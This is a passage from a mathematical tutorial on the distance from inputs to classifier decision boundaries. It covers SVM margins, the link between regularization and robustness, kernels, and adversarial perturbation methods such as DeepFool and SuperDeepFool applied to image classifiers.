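| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

All three boundary points satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around x first touches the hyperplane. The ball is round for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ∞, so the two touch the hyperplane at different points. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to the difference between the top score and each of the others, and the distance is the smallest result.

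### Why random noise is less harmful

The formula also explains why random noise can leave a prediction unchanged when a much smaller adversarial perturbation changes it. Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST has 784 weights, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01, and an image has a score of 0.784. Since ‖w‖₁ = 7.84, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.001 per pixel, or 0.784 in total, which brings it to zero.

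If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. The total change in the score then has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, which is 1/28 of the change needed. The noise would have to be about 12 times larger to change the prediction 1% of the time.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a general bound for linear classifiers. They defined robustness to noise as the largest ℓ2 norm at which a perturbation in a random direction changes the prediction with probability at most δ. For δ below 1/12, this norm is at least √d / √(2 ln(2/δ)) times the boundary distance, where d is the input dimension. For d = 784 pixels and δ = 1%, the factor is 8.6. They then trained a linear SVM to separate the MNIST digits 4 and 5. Its mean boundary distance was 0.08 and its mean noise robustness was 0.97, a ratio of 12.

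### Choosing the boundary with the largest margin

Training a classifier requires labelled examples. Let y be +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. *Linear Classification of data with Support Vector Machines* (2016) defines two margins for a labelled example:

- The functional margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive if the prediction is correct.
- The geometric margin is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂, which is the signed margin in the ℓ2 norm: the boundary distance, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong.

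Multiplying w and b by 10 makes every functional margin 10 times larger but leaves the boundary where it was. The geometric margin does not change, since ‖w‖₂ grows by the same factor.

If some hyperplane separates the two classes of training examples, infinitely many do. The hard-margin SVM picks the one whose smallest geometric margin is largest. To turn this into a convenient optimization problem, fix the scale of w and b so that the smallest functional margin equals 1. The smallest geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and making it as large as possible means making ‖w‖₂ as small as possible:

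minimize ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the problem from the distance formula in this way. The same argument works for other norms. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) credits a 1999 result by Mangasarian for showing that the empty band between the classes has width 2/‖w‖*. For example, maximizing the smallest ℓ∞ distance means minimizing ‖w‖₁.

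For two positive examples, (1, 1) and (3, 0), and one negative example, (−1, −1), the solution is w = (1/2, 1/2) and b = 0, so the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The functional margins are 1, 1.5 and 1. Since ‖w‖₂ = 1/√2, the distances are √2 ≈ 1.41, 2.12 and 1.41.

No other line that separates the classes has a larger minimum distance to the points. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2√2 apart. If their predicted classes differ, the second inequality for ρ implies that the smaller of their distances to the boundary is at most half of that, or √2. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) gives the general rule that the largest possible margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. Here the positive hull is the segment from (1, 1) to (3, 0), and its nearest point to (−1,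 −1) is (1, 1).

The support vectors are the examples with a functional margin of exactly 1, here (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They alone determine the solution, so deleting (3, 0) or moving it farther out on its own side would not change the boundary.

### How the SVM margin differs from average robustness

Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that the SVM margin is the smallest distance from the training points to the decision boundary, whereas their measure of robustness is the average distance. The average is also unsigned, and it is taken over the whole data distribution rather than a training set.

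Moving the boundary in the example parallel to itself shows how much this matters:

| Boundary | Distance at (1, 1) | Distance at (3, 0) | Distance at (−1, −1) | Smallest signed margin | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| x₁ + x₂ = −1 | 2.12 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.89 |
| x₁ + x₂ = −5 | 4.95 | 5.66 | 2.12 (wrong) | −2.12 | 4.24 |

The first row is the SVM solution. In the second row, the line is closer to the negative example. This increases the mean distance, because the line moves away from two points and towards only one, but it halves the smallest distance. In the last row, the line has passed the negative example, and the classifier labels all three points as positive. The unsigned mean is the highest of the three rows even though one prediction is wrong, whereas the smallest signed margin is negative because of the error.

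A large margin on the training set also guarantees little about inputs far from the training examples. ρ changes by at most the distance the input moves, so a new input at distance r from a training example is at least the margin minus r from the boundary. This bound guarantees nothing once r exceeds the margin.

The mean distance has a limit of its own that no training method can overcome. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that a linear classifier makes no errors. Every distance is then equal to its signed margin, and in the average over both classes the intercept cancels. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean inputs of the two classes,

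mean distance = w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version that also covers imperfect classifiers, by adding a term that grows with the error rate. Therefore, if the class means are close together, an accurate linear classifier's boundary is close to a typical input.

They illustrated this with tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They added a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtracted it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, but not by orientation. For images of 2 × 2 pixels and a = 0.05, its mean distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.1. A quadratic classifier that responds to the orientation of the line is also perfectly accurate, and its mean distance is 0.71 however small a is.

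### Soft margins and the hinge loss

If no hyperplane separates the training examples, the hard-margin problem has no solution. Even if one does, a single unusual example can force a very small margin. The soft-margin SVM therefore gives each example an error variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, which measures how far its functional margin may fall short of 1:

minimize ½‖w‖₂² + C · Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

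The constant C controls how heavily the objective penalizes a shortfall. At the solution, each ξᵢ is as small as the constraint allows, which is max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), known as the hinge loss.

Suppose the boundary from the example stays at w = (1/2, 1/2) and b = 0, and we add two more positive examples. The point (0.5, 0.5) has a functional margin of 0.5. The classifier labels it correctly, but it lies inside the band around the boundary, so its hinge loss is 0.5. The point (−1, 0) is on the wrong side, with a functional margin of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5. A correctly classified example beyond the band has a loss of zero, however far away it is. Retraining with the new points would move the boundary by an amount that depends on C.

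The solution no longer maximizes the smallest distance. A small C allows more shortfalls, which makes ‖w‖₂ smaller and the band wider, while a large C brings the solution close to the hard-margin solution when one exists.

### Regularization as protection against perturbations

Penalizing the size of a classifier's weights is a form of regularization, usually justified as a way to prevent the classifier from fitting accidental features of the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the penalty also has an exact interpretation in terms of perturbations.

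Suppose that an adversary may move each training input xᵢ by a perturbation δᵢ, as long as the total Σ‖δᵢ‖ is at most c. If no hyperplane separates the training data, then for every w and b,

largest total hinge loss after perturbation = total hinge loss before + c‖w‖*.

Minimizing the worst-case loss on the left is therefore equivalent to minimizing the penalized loss on the right. As in the distance formula, the penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures the perturbations. Perturbations bounded in ℓ2 lead to a penalty on ‖w‖₂, and those bounded in ℓ∞ to a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Standard SVMs penalize the squared norm instead, but Xu and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the constant that weighs the penalty against the loss is changed.

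A perturbation of size s lowers an example's functional margin by at most s‖w‖*, so it raises that example's hinge loss by at most the same amount. With a total budget of c, the adversary therefore cannot raise the total loss by more than c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound because the data are not separable, so every w and b misclassify at least one example or leave it on the boundary. The hinge loss of such an example is already at least 1, and any further fall in its functional margin raises the loss by the same amount. Using the whole budget on this example can therefore raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*.

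As a check, let −1 and 2 be positive examples on a line and −2 and 1 negative ones, so that no threshold separates the classes. With w = 1 and b = 0, the hinge losses at −2, −1, 1 and 2 are 0, 2, 2 and 0. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move the input −1 to −1.5, which raises its loss from 2 to 2.5 and the total from 4 to 4.5. Moving the input 2 to 1.5 would leave its loss at 0, since its functional margin would still be above 1.

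On separable data the equality can fail. For the three points of the earlier example, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the functional margins are 2, 3 and 2. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower any one of them by at most 0.71, so every hinge loss stays at zero. The penalty c‖w‖₂, however, is 0.71. Here the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The shared budget also separates this result from robust accuracy, which allows a perturbation of size ε at every input. Under that rule, the worst-case hinge loss of a linear classifier at each example is

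max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖*),

and the sum of these terms is in general different from the regularized SVM objective. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic, because they assume the worst for all examples at once. That is a reasonable objection for measurement noise in training data. It is weaker for an attacker who can alter every input that the finished classifier receives.

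Xu and colleagues used their result to give a new proof that, under suitable conditions on the penalty and the kernel, SVMs are consistent, meaning that their error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the training set grows. The proof treats test inputs as slightly moved training inputs. For any fixed c, the share of test examples that can be paired with a training example of the same class within distance c tends to 100%, and the penalty bounds the resulting increase in loss.

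### Kernels and the distance in input space

Many classes can only be separated by a curved boundary. A kernel SVM obtains one by using a map Φ to send the inputs to a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and training a linear classifier there. The computation uses only the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, the inner product of two feature vectors, so Φ(x) never has to be computed.

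The distance formula still holds in feature space, where the boundary is flat. The distance from Φ(x) to the hyperplane is |⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b|/‖w‖, and the SVM maximizes the smallest of these distances over the training set. This feature-space distance is not the boundary distance ρ(x), because Φ can stretch some parts of the input space more than others. For example, suppose inputs are positive numbers, Φ(x) = x², and the boundary lies at Φ = 25, or x = 5. The inputs 4 and 6 are both at distance 1 from the boundary, but their feature-space distances are 9 and 11.

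A bound on how much Φ stretches distances turns a margin in feature space into a guarantee in input space. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), has such a bound. Expanding the square gives

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²).

Since 1 − exp(−t) ≤ t for every t ≥ 0, the right side is at most 2γ‖x − x′‖₂². Now suppose that Φ(x) is at distance m from the hyperplane, and let x′ be any input with a different predicted class. The segment from Φ(x) to Φ(x′) crosses the hyperplane, so its length is at least m. Therefore m² ≤ 2γ‖x − x′‖₂², and

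ρ(x) ≥ m/√(2γ).

With γ = 0.5 and m = 0.5, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 can change the prediction. Solving the exact expression for ‖x − x′‖₂ instead of using the inequality raises this bound only to 0.52. With γ = 50, the same m gives a bound of only 0.05.

Without a bound on the stretching, a positive margin in feature space may guarantee no robustness in input space. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 if x = x′ and 0 otherwise. It gives each training example its own dimension, so an SVM can separate any labelling with a positive margin. But the score is b at every input outside the training set. If a training example's label disagrees with the sign of b, the SVM classifies inputs arbitrarily close to it differently, so its distance to the boundary is 0.

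The theorem on regularization also holds in feature space, again for data that are not separable there. With a Gaussian kernel, training data are always separable, so only the upper bound applies.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the mean distance in input space from training images to the decision boundaries of several SVMs. They used two tasks, distinguishing 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, and scaled every image to an ℓ2 norm of 1. They found the distances by numerical search, so the reported means are upper bounds on the true means.

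| Classifier | Test error, digits | Mean distance, digits | Test error, photographs | Mean distance, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Cubic polynomial kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, width parameter 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, width parameter 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The mean distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the boundary from the narrower Gaussian kernel was almost halfway to the other class. On the photographs, every classifier's boundary was much less than halfway, although all but the linear one had about 85% accuracy.

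A narrower kernel has a larger γ, so for a fixed m its guaranteed distance is smaller. The narrower kernel here had the larger measured distance, which is consistent with the guarantee because m differs between the two machines and the guarantee is only a lower bound.

### Maximum margins from gradient descent

A linear classifier can end up with the SVM boundary even if its training objective does not explicitly maximize the margin. Logistic regression minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over the training examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On separable data this loss has no minimum. Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling it doubles the functional margins and lowers the loss further, so ‖w‖₂ grows without limit, but the predictions depend only on the direction w/‖w‖₂.

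Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the hard-margin SVM. The result holds for every separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small fixed step size. If ŵ denotes the SVM solution, then after t steps

w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t.

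This happens because each example pulls on w with a strength of roughly exp(−functional margin). In the three-point example, suppose w = s · (1/2, 1/2). The functional margins are then s at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 1.5s at (3, 0), so (3, 0) pulls about exp(−s/2) times as strongly as (1, 1), ignoring the lengths of the inputs. This ratio is 0.37 at s = 2 and 0.00005 at s = 20. As w grows, only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, continue to affect its direction.

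Convergence is very slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the gap roughly halves. Continued training can therefore move the boundary farther from the training examples long after the loss looks negligible. Meanwhile, the loss on held-out data may rise even as the error rate falls, because a growing ‖w‖₂ increases the penalty for every remaining mistake. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects the theorem to generalization by noting that gradient descent finds the direction with the largest margin among all those that fit the training data, and that standard bounds predict a low test error for predictors with large margins.

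The theorem covers classifiers without an intercept. The usual trick for including one, appending a constant 1 to every input, adds b² to the quantity that the limit minimizes, so the resulting boundary can differ from that of the ordinary SVM. The theorem also requires a loss that falls off exponentially for large functional margins, as the logistic loss does. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) found that exponential tails give the optimal rate of convergence among the losses it analysed. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin separator. For deep networks, a similar preference for small weights does not directly imply a large boundary distance, because the score is no longer linear in the input.

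The choice of separator also depends on the training algorithm. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, also classified every training example correctly but did not converge to the ℓ2 maximum-margin separator. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges for small enough steps to the separator with the largest margin relative to ‖w‖₁. By the distance formula, this separator maximizes the smallest ℓ∞ distance to the training examples instead of the smallest ℓ2 distance.

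## Linear approximation and DeepFool

The distance formula for linear classifiers does not apply directly to a neural network, because the network's scores are not linear in the input. Near x, however, each score is close to its tangent plane, the linear function with the same value and slopes at x. Replacing every score with its tangent plane gives a linear classifier, and the distance from x to that classifier's boundary is the linearised distance, ρ̃(x).

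Let fₖ be the score of class k and ∇fₖ(x) its gradient, the list of its slopes at x in each of the d input directions. After a perturbation e, the tangent plane has the height

fₖ(x) + ∇fₖ(x)·e.

Let i be the predicted class at x. The height of its tangent plane minus that of another class j is a linear score, so the distance formula from the previous section applies to it. The smallest result over all j is the linearised distance:

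ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖*.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. Suppose classes A, B and C have scores of 10, 8 and 6, and the gradient of A's score differs from B's by a vector of norm 1 and from C's by a vector of norm 8. The linearised distance is 2/1 = 2 to B and 4/8 = 0.5 to C, so C is four times closer despite having the lowest score. The score margin is 2 however close C is, which makes it a poor substitute for distance. Finding the smallest distance requires a gradient for every class, or 1,000 gradients per image on ImageNet. Some training methods also use this linearised distance in their loss.

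### When the linearised distance is exact

Many image classifiers consist of ReLU units, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the scores are affine functions of the input (linear plus a constant) as long as no unit's z changes sign. The input space therefore divides into pieces, and within each piece the tangent planes match the scores exactly.

Let l(x) be the radius of the largest ball around x on which all scores are affine. Etmann and colleagues proved that ρ̃(x) = ρ(x) if l(x) ≥ ρ(x). This holds because the smallest class-changing perturbation then stays inside the ball, where the network equals its linear approximation.

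The condition involves the unknown ρ(x), but one can compare l(x) with ρ̃(x) instead. If ρ̃(x) is smaller than l(x), the predicted class changes at distance ρ̃(x) and nowhere nearer. Otherwise, the class does not change inside the ball, so the boundary is at least l(x) away. Either way, ρ(x) ≥ min(l(x), ρ̃(x)). This lower bound is often small because the affine pieces of trained networks are small. Etmann and colleagues note that such networks typically violate the condition.

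A classifier with a single number as its input shows what can go wrong. It predicts the positive class when this score is above zero:

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1).

| Inputs | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 + x | 1 |
| above 1 | 6 − 4x | −4 |

At x = 0.5 the score is 1.5 and the slope is 1, so the linearised distance is 1.5 and the predicted boundary point is −1. But the score is 1 for all x ≤ 0, so there is no boundary on that side. In the opposite direction, the score rises to 2 and then falls to zero at x = 1.5, so the true distance is 1.0. The theorem does not apply because the ball on which the score is affine has a radius of only 0.5.

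The formula can also give the correct distance when the condition fails. At x = 1.1, the score is 1.6 and the slope is −4, so the linearised distance is 0.4. This is the true distance, although the score is affine only within 0.1 of the input.

The linearised distance can also be too small. The parabola from the first section is the boundary of a classifier with the score x₂ − x₁². The point (1.207, −0.457) is at a true ℓ2 distance of 1 from this boundary. Its score is −1.914 and the gradient there is (−2.414, 1), with norm 2.613, so the linearised distance is 1.914/2.613 ≈ 0.73. In general, ρ̃ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ρ.

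### Agreement with attacks, and saliency maps

Etmann and colleagues tested the approximation on networks of varying robustness. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings, changing the weight of a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss to vary the robustness. For each network, they ran three attacks on 1,000 validation images and compared the resulting ℓ2 distances with ρ̃.

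The median linearised distance was a fairly realistic estimate of the median distances found by the attacks. For one network per dataset, the researchers also compared ρ̃ image by image with the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. The two distances were strongly correlated, even on ImageNet.

This is good evidence that ρ̃ can rank inputs by their distance from the boundary, at least in networks like these. It is weaker evidence about the size of the error, since two quantities can correlate perfectly while one is always twice the other. The attack distances are also only upper bounds on the true distances. Etmann and colleagues suspect that the gradient penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, which may have helped the approximation.

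Their main aim was to explain an observation about saliency maps. A saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score, drawn as an image. For ordinary networks it usually looks like noise, but for robust networks it often shows recognizable parts of the input image. In a linear two-class classifier without an intercept,

ρ(x) = |w·x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos δ|,

where δ is the angle between x and w. The saliency map is w itself. For images of equal norm, the distance is therefore largest when the map points in the same direction as the image, or in exactly the opposite one. Etmann and colleagues call |x·∇f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ the alignment of the image with its saliency map.

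The relation partly holds for ReLU networks. If a network has no bias terms (constants added inside the network), doubling the input doubles every score, and each score equals x·∇f(x). The linearised distance then equals the alignment computed from the difference between two classes' gradients. Bias terms add a correction, so the two quantities are no longer exactly equal.

In the experiments, networks with a larger median boundary distance also had a larger median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment levelled off. For individual images, Etmann and colleagues found a strong correlation on MNIST but no visible one on ImageNet, so a clear saliency map does not indicate that a particular photograph is far from the boundary. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because the black areas of an MNIST image contribute nothing to x·∇f(x), even if the map has large values there.

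### The steps of DeepFool

A single linear approximation uses only the slopes at x, which may be quite different near the boundary. DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, recomputes the approximation as it moves:

1. Compute the scores and their gradients at the current point, starting from x.
2. Find the class j with the smallest linearised distance from the original class i.
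3. Move to the nearest point at which the tangent planes of i and j meet. With g = ∇fⱼ − ∇fᵢ, the ℓ2 step is ((fᵢ − fⱼ)/‖g‖₂²) · g.
4. If the predicted class is still i, return to step 1.
5. Add up the steps and lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, so that it crosses the boundary.

The target class j can change from one round to the next. For the ℓ∞ norm, the second step divides by ‖g‖₁, and the third step moves every entry by the same amount, (fᵢ − fⱼ)/‖g‖₁, in the direction given by the sign of g.

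From the point near the parabola, DeepFool takes the following path:

| Steps taken | Current point | Score | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.207, −0.457) | −1.914 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.530, −0.177) | −0.458 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.302, 0.039) | −0.052 | 1.03 |
| 3 | (0.279, 0.077) | −0.001 | 1.07 |

After three steps the point is practically on the boundary, at a distance of 1.07 from the original input. The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.25), at a distance of 1. DeepFool then lengthens the perturbation by 2%, which increases its result to 1.09.

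The error arises because each step takes the shortest path to the approximate boundary from the current point, not from the starting point. The early steps go too far to the left, and the later ones only close the remaining gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say it may not converge to the smallest perturbation. It also stops at the first class change it finds, even if another part of the boundary is closer to the starting point.

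When the input is a single number and there are two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, so it has the same weaknesses. In the ReLU example, it jumps from 0.5 to −1, where the slope is zero, so the next step would require dividing by zero.

### Results from 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the slower search of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The table, taken from the 2016 conference version of their paper, gives the mean ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's ℓ2 norm.

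| Network and data | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | not measured | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not measured | 0.047 |

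DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's predictions with perturbations that averaged about 1/500 of the image's norm. It usually needed fewer than three iterations. On the Network in Network model, it took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 seconds for the search method of Szegedy and colleagues.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is somewhat unfair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them, so many images received a larger perturbation than necessary. The fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm better than ℓ2. When they measured perturbations in ℓ∞, the gap for LeNet on MNIST shrank from a factor of 5 to 2.6 (0.10 for DeepFool against 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method).

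All these figures are upper bounds, and later searches found smaller perturbations. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) compared DeepFool with the best result of three methods, including a search that evaluated the network about 30,000 to 50,000 times per image. DeepFool's mean distance was 30% larger on MNIST and 22% larger on CIFAR-10. These averages cover only correctly classified images fairly close to the boundary.

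### The parallel-gradient condition and SuperDeepFool

Let p be a boundary point nearest to x in the ℓ2 norm, and let f be the difference between the two scores that tie at p. If the boundary is smooth at p and ∇f(p) is nonzero, the smallest perturbation, p − x, must be parallel to ∇f(p). The ball of radius ρ(x) around x touches the boundary at p without crossing it, so the two surfaces have the same tangent plane there. The line from x to p is perpendicular to that plane because it is a radius of the ball. The gradient ∇f(p) is also perpendicular to the plane because f is zero along the boundary.

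This condition uses the gradient at the boundary point, whereas DeepFool's first step uses the gradient at x. At the point on the parabola nearest x, the perturbation (−0.707, 0.707) is parallel to the gradient (−1, 1). At the point where DeepFool stops, the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is 31°.

A point can pass the test without being the nearest. If the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and x lies 0.2 from its centre, the nearest point is 0.8 away and the farthest is 1.2 away, and both pass. In a ReLU network, the nearest point may be at a corner of the boundary, where no single gradient exists.

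Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, applied the test to DeepFool on three CIFAR-10 networks. They measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image, which is 1 if the two are parallel. It was 0.89 for the small LeNet, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. They also found that many perturbations for ResNet-18 still changed the class when shortened by several percent, so DeepFool had overshot the boundary as well as moved in a poor direction.

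Differences in curvature probably explain why these cosines may seem hard to reconcile with the tight correlation that Etmann and colleagues found. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the size of a network's second derivatives relative to its gradient. The average was 74 for an ordinary network and 1.7 for one they trained on adversarial examples. The gradient penalty that Etmann and colleagues used may also have produced networks with low curvature, for which a linear approximation works better.

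SuperDeepFool adds one correction to DeepFool. After DeepFool has reached a point x̃ in another class, the algorithm computes w, the gradient of the new class's score minus that of the original class, at x̃. It then replaces the perturbation r = x̃ − x by its projection onto w:

r ← (r·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

This is the shortest perturbation from x to the plane that passes through x̃ and is perpendicular to w. It is never longer than r, but it may end back in the original class. If it does, DeepFool resumes from the new point, and another projection follows. Without the 2% extension, the successive boundary points on the parabola are at distances of 1.07, 1.04 and 1.01 from the start.

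The gains on real networks were larger. The table shows median ℓ2 distances and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Network and data | DeepFool distance | SuperDeepFool distance | DeepFool gradients | SuperDeepFool gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 | 25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 | 49 |
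| Network with certified training, MNIST | 5.31 | 1.37 | 43 | 52 |

The cosines for ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 rose to 0.72 and 0.80. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proposed a later minimum-norm attack, which found a median of 0.10 on the ordinary ResNet-50 but used 900 gradient computations.

DeepFool's excess here is far greater than the 22% to 30% that Brau and colleagues found. They used different networks and left out images far from the boundary, where a linear approximation is likely to be worse. Correcting DeepFool's results by a fixed factor would therefore be unreliable.

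Shortening DeepFool's perturbation without changing its direction removes only part of its excess length. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a search along that direction reduced the perturbation's length from 1.02 to 0.87, while SuperDeepFool found a perturbation of length 0.76 without such a search.

An inaccurate estimate can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling increased the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

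SuperDeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest point either. The SuperDeepFool paper proves that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if they start close enough to it and the gradient is not too small and does not change too quickly. It also proves that repeated projections lead either to a perturbation parallel to the gradient or to one that shrinks to zero. It does not prove that the full algorithm, which combines these steps and projections, converges.

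### Error bounds close to the boundary

Brau and colleagues bounded the error of a simpler estimate, t(x). It uses a straight line from x in the direction of fastest approach to the boundary, according to the gradient at x. The estimate t(x) is the distance from x to the point where this line first meets the real boundary. Because that point lies on the boundary, t(x) is an upper bound on ρ(x), unlike the linearised distance.

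Their theorem concerns a smooth score whose boundary is bounded and has a nonzero gradient everywhere. For any number c between √2 and 2, there is a distance σ such that every input within σ of the boundary satisfies

t(x)/c ≤ ρ(x) ≤ t(x).

Close to the boundary, the gradient at x is nearly parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary is nearly flat. The line must then meet the boundary at a distance not much greater than the shortest distance. For the point near the parabola, t(x) = 1.21. With c = 1.461, the inequality gives a ρ(x) between 0.83 and 1.21, and the true value is 1.

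Brau and colleagues chose 1.461 because it maximizes a lower bound on σ. In a zone around the boundary where every input has a unique nearest boundary point and the gradient is never zero, that bound is

0.135 × (smallest gradient norm) / (largest norm of the second derivatives).

If the score is linear, its second derivatives are zero and σ has no limit, but σ may be tiny if the score is strongly curved.

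The theorem is difficult to apply to real networks. ReLU networks have kinks, which violate the smoothness assumption, although Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for the network. Nobody can compute the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative over the whole zone for a large network, so Brau and colleagues estimated σ from test images. With c = 1.461, the estimates were 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for a set of traffic signs, each on its network's own pixel scale. Only 11% to 16% of the images in their distance comparison were within these distances of the boundary. Farther away, t(x) can be less accurate than DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.48 according to t(x), 0.35 according to DeepFool and 0.28 according to the best available estimate.

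They then ran four attacks, limiting each perturbation to a norm of t(x)/1.461. On MNIST and the traffic signs, no attack succeeded on any image within the estimated σ. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a few attacks did, so the estimated σ was too large for those two networks.

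## Searching for the nearest boundary point

DeepFool is one of many minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Any class-changing perturbation e that an attack finds gives an upper bound, ρ(x) ≤ ‖e‖, because ρ(x) is the infimum of the norms of all such perturbations. Running the classifier once on x + e shows whether the class has changed, regardless of how the attack found e. If several attacks succeed on the same input, the smallest of their perturbations gives the tightest bound.

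A failed search gives no bound. The attack has evaluated the classifier at a finite number of points, and an untested point closer to x may have a different class. Croce and Hein note that computing the smallest perturbation exactly is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. They also found that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate its size. Ruling out a smaller perturbation requires a proof. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) obtained such proofs by formal verification in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*.

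### Minimum-norm attacks and attacks at a fixed ε

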